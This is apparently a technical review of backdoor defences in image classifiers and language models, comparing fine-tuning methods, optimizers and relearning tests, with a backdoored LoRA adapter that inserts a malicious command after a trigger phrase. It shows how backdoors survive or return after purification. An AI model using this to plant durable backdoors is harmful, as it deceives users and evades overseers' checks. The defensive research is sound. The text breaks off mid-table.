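| Method | BadNets, radius 1 | BadNets, radius 3 | Blended, radius 1 | Blended, radius 3 |
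|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 96.43% | 95.60% | 99.73% | 99.78% |
| Vanilla fine-tuning | 26.30% | 71.24% | 71.80% | 82.17% |
| Super-fine-tuning | 46.35% | 73.15% | 88.68% | 95.23% |
| FT-SAM | 17.74% | 54.79% | 72.71% | 91.93% |
| FST | 1.43% | 4.01% | 3.56% | 12.64% |
| D3 | 0.76% | 1.24% | 0.14% | 2.74% |

These networks have working backdoors despite their flat weights, so flatness alone is not enough to remove a backdoor. Their backdoors also resist the methods that rely on gradients of the clean loss, which is consistent with the experiments by Pham and colleagues. The two methods that push the last layer away from its original weights succeed in almost every case, though FST becomes less effective as the radius grows.

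This makes flatness alone an unlikely explanation, but Wei and colleagues didn't measure the curvature of these networks, so the radius is only a proxy for flatness. The attacker they tested was also only mildly prepared. An attacker who knows that the defender will move the last layer could instead train the earlier layers to make triggered images look like the target class, so that the backdoor survives with many different last layers.

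### Separating curvature from distance

None of these five papers seems to report both curvature and distance for the same repaired networks. Karim and colleagues give the curvature after fine-tuning but not how far the weights moved. Wei and colleagues plot how much the last layer changed under vanilla fine-tuning and under D3, but don't give the curvature afterwards.

Measuring both flatness and distance would be a start, but a correlation wouldn't separate their effects, because weights that move further may also end up somewhere flatter. The experiment has to control one while changing the other. To control distance, one can pull the weights back after each step to a chosen distance from the backdoored ones, much as D3 already restricts their length.

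| Fine-tuning on clean images | If flatness removes backdoors | If distance removes backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce curvature but stay close | ASR falls | ASR stays high |
| Move far but keep curvature the same | ASR stays high | ASR falls |
| Move far in random directions that keep the clean loss low | depends on the curvature reached | ASR falls |

Moving the weights in random directions tests whether any long move removes the backdoor. If only the directions chosen by FST or D3 work, the total distance matters less than the change in the features. For the same reason, the experiment should record the distance separately for the last layer and the earlier layers, and include runs that change only the last layer or only the earlier ones.

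A comparison of these methods should measure curvature and distance relative to the size of the weights, so that rescaling a layer doesn't affect them, and compute curvature separately for the clean loss and the loss on triggered images. All runs should start from the same backdoored networks, some poisoned at 1% and some at 10%, and use the same clean images and number of steps. The comparison should also include vanilla fine-tuning at several learning rates, since it might match the specialised methods once its steps are large enough.

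A control experiment should apply the same fine-tuning to a benign network. If its largest eigenvalue also drops from about 20 to 3, the flattening is a by-product of training on a few hundred images and is mostly unrelated to the backdoor.

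## SGD, Adam and Muon compared

Optimizers turn the same gradient into steps of very different lengths, so changing the optimizer can affect a backdoor even if the learning rate stays the same. Image classifiers trained on poisoned data with Adam learn slightly stronger backdoors than those trained with SGD, but larger steps may explain part of the difference. There is much less evidence on removing backdoors. The evidence on Muon, a newer optimizer for large language models, is indirect.

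### Three update rules

SGD with momentum keeps a running sum m of past gradients and moves each weight in proportion to it:

m ← βm + g

w ← w − ηm

Here g is the gradient, η is the learning rate, and β is usually 0.9. If the gradient stays constant, m grows to ten times the gradient.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

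v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. Common settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. On the first step, m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals |g|, so their ratio is ±1 and the weight moves by about η whatever the size of the gradient. The table shows how far a weight moves on its first step.

| Gradient | SGD at 0.01 | Adam at 0.001 |
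|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0005 |

For a gradient of 0.0001, Adam moves the weight 1,000 times as far as SGD, even though Adam's learning rate is ten times smaller. Once SGD's momentum has built up, Adam still moves the weight 100 times as far.

Adam's later steps also depend on how consistent the gradient is. If a parameter's gradient averages 0.0001 but fluctuates by about 0.001 from batch to batch, its average step is only about a tenth of η.

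Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. It adds up past gradients as SGD does, then splits the resulting matrix into USVᵀ. The columns of U and V are directions, and the singular values on the diagonal of S measure how strongly the gradient acts along each pair of them. Muon sets all the nonzero singular values to 1, which gives the update

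W ← W − ηUVᵀ

A few rounds of matrix multiplication approximate UVᵀ, so Muon doesn't have to compute the full decomposition.

Suppose the gradient matrix has the rows (1, 0.98) and (0.98, 1). It has a strong component with a singular value of 1.98, which changes the weights in each row together, and a weak one with a singular value of 0.02, which changes them in opposite directions. Leaving out the learning rate, the first steps are:

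| Optimizer | Rows of the update | Strong component | Weak component |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (1, 0.98), (0.98, 1) | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| Adam | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Adam evens out the update sizes of individual weights, which in this example removes the weak component entirely, while Muon evens out the update sizes along different directions. If the gradient had the rows (1.98, 0) and (0, 0.02), each component would affect a single, separate weight, and Adam and Muon would take the same step.

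Adam and Muon also take steps of different lengths at the same learning rate η. In a layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, Adam's first step is about 4,096η long, while a Muon step is at most 64η long.

### Trigger neurons with small clean gradients

In Zhu and colleagues' Blended network, vanilla fine-tuning barely moved the weights that had near-zero gradients on clean images. Adam should move such weights more easily.

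In the toy model with one trigger weight, the backdoor stops working once b falls from 0.6 to 0.4. If the trigger neuron responds weakly to clean cats (t = 0.5), SGD without momentum takes about 17,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, while Adam takes about 200 at the same rate. If the response were only 0.005, SGD would need over a hundred times as many steps, but Adam would still need about 200.

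This alone doesn't mean Adam will remove a backdoor. Like SGD, it can't move a trigger weight whose clean gradient is zero, and it strengthens the backdoor if the trigger neuron responds to clean images of the attacker's target class. If the neuron responds to several classes, their gradients may partly cancel, which makes Adam's steps smaller too. Adam also enlarges the steps of ordinary weights with small gradients, so it may reduce clean accuracy.

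However, there is some reason to expect that letting low-gradient weights move would preserve clean accuracy. Karim and colleagues rely on this in FIP's accuracy penalty, which is a million times as strong for a weight with a typical gradient of 0.1 as for one with a gradient of 0.0001. Adam has a similar but much milder bias toward moving low-gradient weights. SGD would move the first weight a thousand times as far as the second, whereas Adam moves both about equally far.

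### Attack success by optimizer, trigger and network

The most direct comparison of optimizers on poisoned data comes from a study of which images an attacker should poison, *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, using SGD and Adam at two learning rates each. The table gives the networks' ASRs when the attacker picks images at random, averaged over five runs. The poisoning rate is 1%, or 0.5% for the optimized trigger, a pattern computed in advance to mislead a clean network.

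| Trigger | Network | SGD, 0.01 | SGD, 0.02 | Adam, 0.0005 | Adam, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | VGG16 | 91.6% | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| BadNets | ResNet18 | 93.3% | 93.8% | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| BadNets | PreAct-ResNet18 | 93.1% | 94.3% | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| Blended | VGG16 | 82.7% | 83.6% | 87.3% | 88.6% |
| Blended | ResNet18 | 85.5% | 88.1% | 89.7% | 90.0% |
| Blended | PreAct-ResNet18 | 86.4% | 88.1% | 89.3% | 89.6% |
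| ISSBA | VGG16 | 74.1% | 76.3% | 79.5% | 81.1% |
| ISSBA | ResNet18 | 76.9% | 80.6% | 82.2% | 82.7% |
| ISSBA | PreAct-ResNet18 | 77.9% | 80.3% | 82.0% | 82.2% |
| Optimized | VGG16 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| Optimized | ResNet18 | 97.9% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Optimized | PreAct-ResNet18 | 98.2% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 98.2% |

For the first three triggers, Adam gives a higher ASR than SGD in every row, at either learning rate. The optimized trigger works about equally well with both optimizers, probably because its ASR is close to 100%.

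The step size explains at least part of this. Over the nine rows for BadNets, Blended and ISSBA, doubling SGD's learning rate to 0.02 raises the ASR by 1.7 percentage points on average, and switching from there to Adam at 0.001 adds another 2.3 points. SGD's ASR was still rising at 0.02, so a rate of 0.05 or 0.1 might close much of the remaining gap. The Adam rates are also uncertain, because the paper's text gives them as 0.001 and 0.002.

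There is little sign that Adam favours faint triggers in particular. From the lowest SGD rate to the highest Adam rate, the average ASR rises by 1.7 points for BadNets, 4.5 for Blended and 5.7 for ISSBA, but the faint triggers also had more room to improve. In relative terms, the share of triggered images on which the attack fails drops by 24% for BadNets, 30% for Blended and 24% for ISSBA.

Li, Sun and colleagues studied a problem for attackers who choose which images to poison by first running a trial attack on their own network. If the victim uses a different optimizer or network, the chosen images generally work less well than images from a trial that matched the victim's settings.

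Their main table shows this less clearly. For Blended on VGG16, choosing images through a trial attack with SGD adds 8.4 points to the ASR if the victim also uses SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, but only 5.1 if the victim uses Adam at 0.001. Their own selection method involves no trial attack, but its benefit also shrinks, from 5.6 to 2.4 points. Much of the decline may be because random images already achieve a higher ASR with Adam.

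To separate the optimizer's effect from that of step size, Wang and Zhao chose learning rates for SGD (10⁻⁴) and Adam (10⁻⁶) that were meant to keep the effective steps comparably small. They describe the optimizer's influence as minor. However, the steps match only roughly. Ignoring momentum, they are equal for a gradient of 0.01, but Adam takes larger steps than SGD when gradients are smaller. The teacher also learned the backdoor almost perfectly, which leaves little room for the optimizers to differ.

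### Attacks on networks trained with Adam

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger effect of the optimizer, but for attacks that do not use a trigger. Feature Collision and Convex Polytope alter a few training images so that the network misclassifies one particular, unaltered test image. The papers that introduced them tested both attacks only on networks trained with Adam.

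In the main text, Schwarzschild and colleagues report that the success rates fell to 51.00% and 19.09% when they used SGD with data augmentation, meaning random flips and crops of the training images. They conclude that SGD makes networks significantly harder to poison. That doesn't follow from these figures, because the optimizer and the augmentation changed at once. An appendix partly separates them:

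| Victim's training | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Original setting, Adam | 92% | 88% |
| Adam, normalized and augmented images | 42% | 37% |
| SGD, normalized and augmented images | 51% | 12% |

Most of the drop occurs before the switch to SGD. After the switch, Feature Collision's success rate rises by nine points and Convex Polytope's falls by 25. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so the rise could easily be chance, but the fall probably isn't. The appendix gives 12% where the main text gives 19.09%, and 100 trials cannot produce 19.09%.

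Even the last two rows don't isolate the optimizer's effect. For the network in the Feature Collision test, Schwarzschild and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.001 with Adam and 0.01 with SGD, and the SGD network was more accurate on clean images (85.9% against 82.4%). For the Convex Polytope test, it is unclear what changed, because their list of trained networks includes no ResNet-18 trained with Adam.

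They also tested two real backdoor attacks, both of which already used SGD. Adding normalization and augmentation cut the success rate of a clean-label backdoor from 86% to 1%, and that of a backdoor with a hidden trigger from 69% to 11%. Normalization and augmentation can evidently matter far more than the optimizer. But their effect depends on the attack. In Li, Sun and colleagues' experiments with VGG16, random crops and flips lowered the success rate of BadNets only from 95.0% to 91.6%, and raised that of Blended from 79.5% to 82.7%.

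### Muon and rare associations

A backdoor in a language model is an association between a trigger and an output that occurs rarely in the training data. Muon seems to be good at learning rare associations. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model to answer questions about the invented biographies of over 200,000 people. A few of these people appeared often in the training data and most appeared rarely. Muon, Adam and SGD with momentum all learned the biographies of the frequent people almost perfectly. Muon did best on the rare people, followed by Adam and then SGD with momentum.

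Another experiment suggests that Muon helps mostly in the feed-forward layers and in the value and output matrices of the attention layers. Earlier research had identified these parts as the ones that store facts. After 10,000 training steps on web text, a model trained with Adam had a loss of 3.92 on new text, and one trained with Muon had a loss of 3.57. Using Muon only for those parts gave 3.59, about 94% of the improvement. Using it only for the query and key matrices, which control what words the model relates to each other, gave 3.89.

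Wang and colleagues explain this with a model of a single matrix that stores many associations. The singular values of its gradient reflect how often each association occurs, and Muon evens them out, so rare associations are learned as fast as common ones. They prove that after one large Muon step, the model is nearly as likely to answer correctly on the worst-learned association as on the best-learned one. After a step of plain gradient descent, the probability of a correct answer on the worst-learned association can be close to zero. Adam can produce either result, depending on whether the associations share weights, as in the two small matrices above. The proof assumes that different associations have perpendicular representations, which is only approximately true in real networks.

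If a trigger behaves like a rare fact, Muon should need fewer poisoned examples than Adam to learn it. The strengths 1.98 and 0.02 in the small matrix have a ratio of 99 to 1, the same as clean to poisoned examples at a poisoning rate of 1%. The prediction about Muon is an inference, because Wang and colleagues did not use triggers or poisoned data.

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar ranking for memorization. Liu, Wang and Zhang trained language models on a mixture of ordinary text and text with shuffled words, so a model could learn the shuffled sequences only by memorizing them. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the next token of a training sequence after seeing 128 tokens of it. AdamW is a version of Adam with separate weight decay.

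| Optimizer | Ordinary text | Shuffled text |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 88.9% | 65.0% |
| AdamW | 90.1% | 55.8% |
| SGD | 93.4% | 32.9% |

Models trained with Muon also began to memorize the shuffled text earlier. Liu and colleagues suspect that these models start memorizing before they have fully learned the patterns in the data.

This is harder to apply to backdoors, because a model that has memorized each poisoned example separately won't necessarily respond to the trigger in a new text. The attacker needs the model to learn the trigger as a pattern, and on ordinary text, which contains patterns, SGD did best and Muon worst. The biography experiment is therefore a better reason to expect stronger backdoors with Muon, though there too the model had to recall facts about people it had seen.

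One could check this by training the same model with each optimizer on different numbers of poisoned documents, then comparing the ASRs once the models have the same loss on clean text. Testing the models on phrases that resemble the trigger, as Souly and colleagues did, would help show how general a pattern each has learned. This matters in practice because, as Liu and colleagues note, developers already use Muon to train leading language models.

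### Removing a backdoor with different optimizers

The closest thing to a comparison of optimizers for backdoor removal is a 2023 experiment in which Karim and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with several of them. They presented it as a comparison with their own natural gradient method, which changes only the last layer. The table shows averages over six attacks. AdaGrad and RMSProp are older optimizers that, like Adam, divide each gradient by a measure of its past size.

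| Optimizer | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100% | 91.8% |
| AdaGrad | 95.0% | 90.3% |
| RMSProp | 94.0% | 90.3% |
| Adam | 94.6% | 90.3% |
| Natural gradient | 1.2% | 87.7% |

Sharpness-aware minimization left an average ASR of 89.6%. Adam did no better than SGD. Over the four attacks with last-layer results for both optimizers, the average ASR was 96.5% with Adam and 96.3% with SGD.

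This result seems to contradict the idea that Adam's larger steps help remove a backdoor, but it is hard to interpret without knowing each optimizer's learning rate. Karim and colleagues started their natural gradient method at 0.01 and divided the rate by ten every 40 epochs. On that schedule, Adam could move a weight by up to about 0.4 in 100 epochs, even with only one step per epoch. Such large changes would probably have affected the ASR or the clean accuracy more than the table shows, so Adam may have run at a much lower rate.

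When fine-tuning all the layers, Karim and colleagues compared SGD with sharpness-aware minimization and natural gradients, but not with Adam. No published removal experiment seems to have changed only the optimizer while training all the layers and tuning the learning rate for each optimizer.

Using Adam, BERT's usual optimizer, isn't enough to remove a backdoor when the learning rate is low. All of Li, Song and colleagues' backdoors survived at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, at which 1,000 Adam steps move a weight by at most about 0.02.

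Liu and colleagues also found evidence that the optimizer used before fine-tuning may matter. They pretrained small GPT-2 models with either AdamW or Muon, then fine-tuned each on mathematics, programming or following instructions. At equal performance on the new task, a model forgot less of its pretraining if it was fine-tuned with the same optimizer used to pretrain it. SGD made the models forget significantly more. Llama-2-7B, which its developers had pretrained with AdamW, also forgot least with AdamW.

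When every method was tested over a range of learning rates, for any model fine-tuned with LoRA there was a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Comparing the methods only at the rate that was best for learning the new task made LoRA appear to forget less than full fine-tuning.

A defender might therefore erase more of a backdoor by switching to an optimizer that the attacker did not use. This too is an inference, and the switch would probably erase useful knowledge as well. Liu and colleagues approximate forgetting in a layer by

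½ E‖ΔWx‖²

where ΔW is the change in the layer's weights during fine-tuning, x is the layer's input on pretraining data, and E denotes the average over that data. With triggered inputs in place of pretraining data, the same expression would measure how strongly fine-tuning disturbs the backdoor. A useful optimizer for removal would make it large for triggered inputs and small for clean ones.

To find out whether any optimizer does this, one would fine-tune copies of the same backdoored network with SGD, Adam and Muon on the same clean data, at a range of learning rates for each. A fair comparison uses runs that end with the same clean accuracy. If their attack success rates also match, the choice of optimizer affects the backdoor only through the size of its steps.

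## Whether a removed backdoor stays removed

A low attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning shows that the trigger no longer works at the network's current weights, but not how close those weights are to others at which it would work again. They are very close in most published tests, where a few training steps on a handful of poisoned images restore the backdoor but have little effect on a network that never had one.

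The toy model with one trigger weight shows how this can happen. With the ordinary weight fixed at a = 4, the trigger works if the trigger weight b is above 0.4, and the backdoored network has b = 0.6. The table lists three networks on which the trigger fails, and how many gradient steps it takes to make the trigger work on each. Each step trains on a triggered cat labelled "aeroplane", at a learning rate of 0.01.

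| Network | b | ASR | Steps until the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely repaired | 0.35 | 0% | 1 |
| Never backdoored | 0 | 0% | 5 |
| Trained to resist the trigger | −0.4 | 0% | 9 |

The ASR is the same for all three. Under the stricter standard in the middle row, a backdoor is gone if it is as hard to train into the repaired network as into one that never had it.

### Relearning from a few images

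In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) applied this standard to image classifiers. They poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, trained ResNet-18 networks on it, and repaired them with five existing methods. They then retrained each network for five epochs on 1,000 images at a learning rate of 0.01. Of these images, one carried the trigger for the Blended attack, two for LC, five for BadNets and ten for SSBA. They kept the numbers this low because ten BadNets images would have given even a clean network a much higher ASR.

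The table gives the ASR averaged over the four attacks and for Blended alone. I-BAU trains a network to resist the input changes that mislead it most. BTI-DBF reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the network to ignore it. In "exact purification", the defender knows the real trigger and trains the network on triggered images with correct labels.

| Network | After removal | After retraining | Blended, after retraining |
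|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.5% | 83.9% | 54.9% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% | 78.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% | 99.8% |
| Feature Shift Tuning (FST) | 0.7% | 93.9% | 99.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% | 4.9% |

Showing the FST network a single Blended image five times during retraining restored the backdoor almost completely. FST comes from largely the same team and had the lowest ASR of the five methods before retraining. It pushes the final layer's weights far from their backdoored values, which evidently doesn't keep the backdoor from returning. Perhaps the earlier layers still respond to the trigger, and retraining only has to link that response to the attacker's target class again in the final layer.

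Exact purification lasts, but it isn't clear whether it erases the backdoor. On Blended, the exactly purified network learned the backdoor less than the network that had never had one. It may have learned to resist the trigger, like the third network in the toy example.

Some repairs lasted. On a DenseNet-161, FT-SAM kept the LC backdoor's ASR at 12.2% after retraining, and at a poisoning rate of 1%, the ASR of a pruned network with the Blended backdoor stayed at 0.8%. But the ASR just after removal does not reliably predict which repairs will last. FST had lowered the Blended backdoor's ASR on the DenseNet to 0.18%, and retraining raised it to 83.1%.

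Sha and colleagues asked a similar question in 2022, using far more poisoned data. They repaired a BadNets network with super-fine-tuning, then retrained it with 10% of the images poisoned. The ASR returned to 93.5% within two epochs, while a clean network needed seven epochs to reach a similar level. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the clean network took 15 epochs to reach 81.9%, and repaired networks exceeded that in three to six.

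At 0.1%, the repair methods differed more. After three epochs, the ASR was 2.3% for super-fine-tuning and 76.3% for anti-backdoor learning, which tries to isolate poisoned images during training and unlearn them. Large learning rates may therefore leave less of a backdoor behind, though this comparison covers only one attack at one point in training. Sha and colleagues conclude that super-fine-tuning has no strong effect on re-injection, which is hard to reconcile with the difference between two epochs and seven.

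An attacker who can retrain a network has little need for what is left of an old backdoor, so these tests are mainly useful for diagnosing whether the backdoor was really removed. They reflect a practical risk when someone fine-tunes a repaired model on data that still contain a few poisoned examples.

Min and colleagues also developed an attack that does not change the repaired weights. They trained a small generator to add a faint pattern to each triggered image, changing pixels by at most 16/255 of the brightness range, so that the repaired network would respond like a retrained copy of itself. This raised the ASR by 66 percentage points on average. They describe the attack as requiring only queries, but training the generator requires a retrained copy, which can't be made without the repaired weights. Patterns made for one repair method had an average ASR of 32.1% on networks repaired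 by other methods, which better indicates what an attacker without the weights could do.

The patterns barely worked on clean networks, so they don't seem to be ordinary adversarial noise. But this is partly because the training penalised patterns that fooled an exactly purified network. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports a similar attack on traffic-sign classifiers. FT-SAM was about as vulnerable to it as the paper's own pruning method, which kept the ASR below 50% in half the cases.

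### Linear mode connectivity

To see why repaired networks relearn so fast, Min and colleagues examined the weights between the backdoored and the repaired network. The technique, linear mode connectivity, mixes two sets of weights W₀ and W₁ in different proportions,

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

and measures the loss or ASR of each mixture as t goes from 0 to 1. If the loss stays about as low as at the two ends, the networks are linearly connected and probably share a loss basin. If it rises well above both ends, there is a barrier between them.

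Two solutions can share a basin even when there is a loss barrier on the straight line between them. The loss ½(uv − 1)² from earlier is zero at u = 8, v = ⅛ and at u = ⅛, v = 8. Halfway between these points, both weights are about 4.06 and the loss is about 120. But the curve uv = 1 also connects them, and the loss is zero all along it.

Min and colleagues mixed the backdoored network (t = 0) with the repaired one (t = 1) in varying proportions. With exact purification, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed low until t fell below 0.2, when the backdoored network supplied more than 80% of the mixture. With the other methods, the ASR exceeded 20% once t was below 0.5, where it was still 2% or less with exact purification. In the toy model, the trigger works again below t = 0.8 for the barely repaired network and below t = 0.2 for the one trained to resist it.

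The measurements support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that backdoored and repaired networks lie in separate basins. The paper plots backdoor error, which is 1 − attack success rate (ASR), along a line from the backdoored network to the repaired one. This error is near zero at the backdoored end and near 100% at the repaired end, so it has to rise in between, and a rise is not a barrier in the usual sense. The error on clean images hardly changed along the same line.

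More precisely, both networks share a basin of the clean loss, but the repaired one has left the basin of the loss on triggered images. Retraining can therefore restore the backdoor without sacrificing clean accuracy, so the clean images in the retraining set don't prevent its return. When retraining restored the Blended backdoor in the FST network, clean accuracy was almost unchanged, at 93.88% compared with 93.92% before.

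### Path-aware minimization

Min and colleagues' remedy, path-aware minimization (PAM), tries to move the network further from the backdoored weights along this line. It uses clean images, plus images with a trigger reconstructed by BTI-DBF and their correct labels. Each step is

W ← W − η∇L(W + ρd/‖d‖), with d = W₀ − W

PAM resembles sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), but before computing the gradient it moves a distance ρ towards the backdoored network instead of uphill in loss. In the toy model, if the trigger has to fail even at a point 0.3 closer to the backdoored weights, b has to fall to 0.1 instead of just below 0.4.

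The rule doesn't define the first step, because training begins at the backdoored weights W₀, where d is zero and has no direction. Until the weights have moved further than ρ from W₀, PAM computes the gradient at a point beyond W₀ instead of between W₀ and the current weights.

The choice of ρ largely determines how well the repair lasts, as the results for Blended on CIFAR-10 show:

| ρ | Clean accuracy after removal | ASR after removal | ASR after retraining |
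|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03% | 6.33% | 33.29% |
| 0.3 | 93.64% | 2.07% | 10.06% |
| 0.5 | 93.34% | 1.67% | 2.69% |
| 0.9 | 91.99% | 1.00% | 0.30% |

Across the four attacks, the average ASR after retraining was 4.55%, close to the 2.7% for a network that never had a backdoor. Clean accuracy was about two percentage points lower than in the backdoored networks. On Tiny ImageNet, the average ASR after retraining was 7.48% and accuracy fell by almost five percentage points, although the paper's text claims an average ASR below 4.5% on every dataset.

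Min and colleagues used ρ = 0.5 for two of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 for the other two. A defender doesn't know which attack to expect, but can check clean accuracy. Min and colleagues suggest choosing ρ so that this accuracy stays above a set level, such as 92%.

When the reconstructed triggers were combined with SAM instead of PAM, retraining brought the ASR back to between 92% and 100%. Before retraining, SAM had lowered the ASR to below 8% for three of the four backdoors, but only to 42.5% for Blended. For those three, the direction of the extra perturbation seems to matter more to whether the repair lasts than a search for flat weights.

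PAM also depends on how well the defender can reconstruct the trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that BTI-DBF reconstructs it poorly for some attacks, roughly those whose backdoor is entangled with the ordinary task or responds nonlinearly to the trigger. PAM would then move the model away from the wrong behaviour.

### Backdoors in flat regions

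All of this assumes that fine-tuning lowers the ASR in the first place, which it often fails to do for the resilient backdoors that Pham and colleagues designed to lie in flat regions. Along the line from an ordinary backdoored network's weights to its fine-tuned weights, the ASR fell to almost zero. For the resilient backdoors, both the ASR and the loss on triggered images stayed nearly constant along the whole line.

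The table gives the ASR of BadNets after vanilla fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01.

| Dataset and poisoning rate | Ordinary backdoor | Resilient backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 1.79% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 2.98% | 99.90% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB), 10% | 3.09% | 100% |

Training for up to 200 epochs did not help. But flatness is only part of the explanation. The backdoor withstood both vanilla fine-tuning and NAD, a defence that uses a fine-tuned copy of the network as a teacher, only when SAM was combined with the rest of the attack. With SAM alone, the attack success rate fell to 0.72% after NAD. With the rest of the attack but without SAM, it was 80% after NAD and 40.5% after vanilla fine-tuning.

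Pham and colleagues explain the backdoor's resistance to fine-tuning with a bound on how much the loss on the poisoned training data can rise, ½λr², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of that loss's Hessian and r is the distance the weights move. They assume λ is near zero because they trained with SAM, but they don't measure it. The gradients they measured were much smaller early in fine-tuning than for ordinary backdoors, so a small r could account for much of the effect. The bound is 0.025 with λ = 500 and r = 0.01, but 0.1 with λ = 20 and r = 0.1, so a backdoor in a sharper minimum can be better protected from removal if fine-tuning moves the weights less.

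If the networks are as flat as intended, the claim that backdoors are inherently sharp is wrong, and the high eigenvalues that Karim and colleagues measured would come from ordinary poisoned training.

A downloaded model with low curvature may therefore still contain a backdoor, and a defense designed to escape sharp minima may not remove it, because the model may already be in a flat one. When victims train their own models on poisoned data, the attacker doesn't choose the optimizer, but a victim who uses SAM to improve accuracy might still produce a flat backdoor by accident.

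Pham and colleagues' removal tests do not establish that these backdoors are permanent, because the highest learning rate they used was 0.01, a tenth of the peak in super-fine-tuning. On ten classes of ImageNet, fine-tuning at that rate lowered the clean accuracy of an ordinary BadNets network from 89.65% to 51.38%. One of the resilient networks still had 85.19% clean accuracy, with an attack success rate of 76.54%. A defender willing to accept as much loss of accuracy as the ordinary network suffered could have fine-tuned the resilient one much more aggressively.

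### Relearning in language models

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) reports relearning tests on the LoRA adapters that people share to customise language models. The backdoor makes Qwen2.5-0.5B insert a malicious command into its answer after a trigger phrase. To remove it, Fu and Gao find the direction u in which a layer's adapter output changes most when they add a trigger, and delete that direction from the adapter. With u = (1, 0), for instance, an output of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). Across 20 different phrases, this lowered the ASR from 60.4% to 0% without any training.

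They then merged the repaired adapter into the model and trained a new adapter on five poisoned examples at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. They tested the model on 12 prompts after each epoch.

| Starting model | ASR, epoch 1 | ASR, epoch 2 | Loss, epoch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction removed | 100% | 100% | 0.399 |
| Six directions removed, on the input and output sides | 0% | 100% | 1.981 |
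| Original model, no adapter | 0% | 100% | 2.270 |
| Adapter trained on 1,000 benign examples | 0% | 41.7% | 3.020 |

After one epoch, the test distinguishes the barely repaired model from the one that never had a backdoor. After two epochs it no longer does, because five examples are enough to teach the clean model the backdoor too. A higher learning rate would presumably make the test fail sooner. A relearning result therefore means little without a clean control trained at the same learning rate for the same number of steps.

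The number of deleted directions works much like b in the toy model. In a related experiment, Fu and Gao removed directions one at a time. One round left 58% of the adapter's response to the trigger, and the backdoor returned fully in one epoch. Four rounds left 23% of the response, and the ASR after one epoch was 41.7%. Six rounds left 12%, and the ASR after one epoch was 0%. The first-epoch loss was still a little lower than for the original model, so a trace of the backdoor probably remained.

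Two controls show that, at least for these adapters, a large weight change protects the model only if it is in a useful direction. Fu and Gao added random noise to the poisoned adapter until it was as large as the benign one, and the backdoor still reached 100% ASR in one epoch. They also rotated the benign adapter's outputs in random directions, which preserves its size and all its singular values. This removed its resistance, raising the ASR after two epochs from 41.7% to 100%.

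Fu and Gao's defence replaces the deleted directions with ones from a benign adapter. After two epochs, its ASR was about the same as the benign adapter's on a test with 50 prompts and three random seeds (43.3% and 42.0%), though it was lower on the smaller test with 12 prompts (25% and 41.7%). By the third epoch of the smaller test, every starting model in their comparison had an ASR of 100%.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. After pruning defences, 50 poisoned samples were enough to restore a high ASR. The ASR rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify, the paper's own method, and the paper concludes that an attacker would have to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. But the comparison includes only backdoored models, with and without a defence,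 and no model that was never backdoored. It therefore shows that OrthoPurify removes more of the backdoor than pruning does, but not whether any of it remains.

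## Why published results on fine-tuning disagree

Fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 network on clean images to remove a Blended backdoor is one of the most common tests in this field. Even at the same 10% poisoning rate, the published attack success rates (ASRs) after fine-tuning range from under 5% to 97.8%. Differences in learning rate and number of training steps explain much of this range, but not all of it, and some of the published baselines contain errors.

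### One Blended backdoor in two papers

Zhu et al. and Sha et al. started with very similar networks. Both took their attacks from BackdoorBench, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and trained a PreAct-ResNet18. The table compares Zhu et al.'s vanilla fine-tuning with Sha et al.'s conventional fine-tuning and super-fine-tuning, which cycles between low and high learning rates.

| | Zhu and colleagues, vanilla | Sha and colleagues, conventional | Sha and colleagues, super-fine-tuning |
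|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | PreAct-ResNet18 | PreAct-ResNet18 | PreAct-ResNet18 |
| Optimizer | SGD, momentum 0.9 | SGD | SGD |
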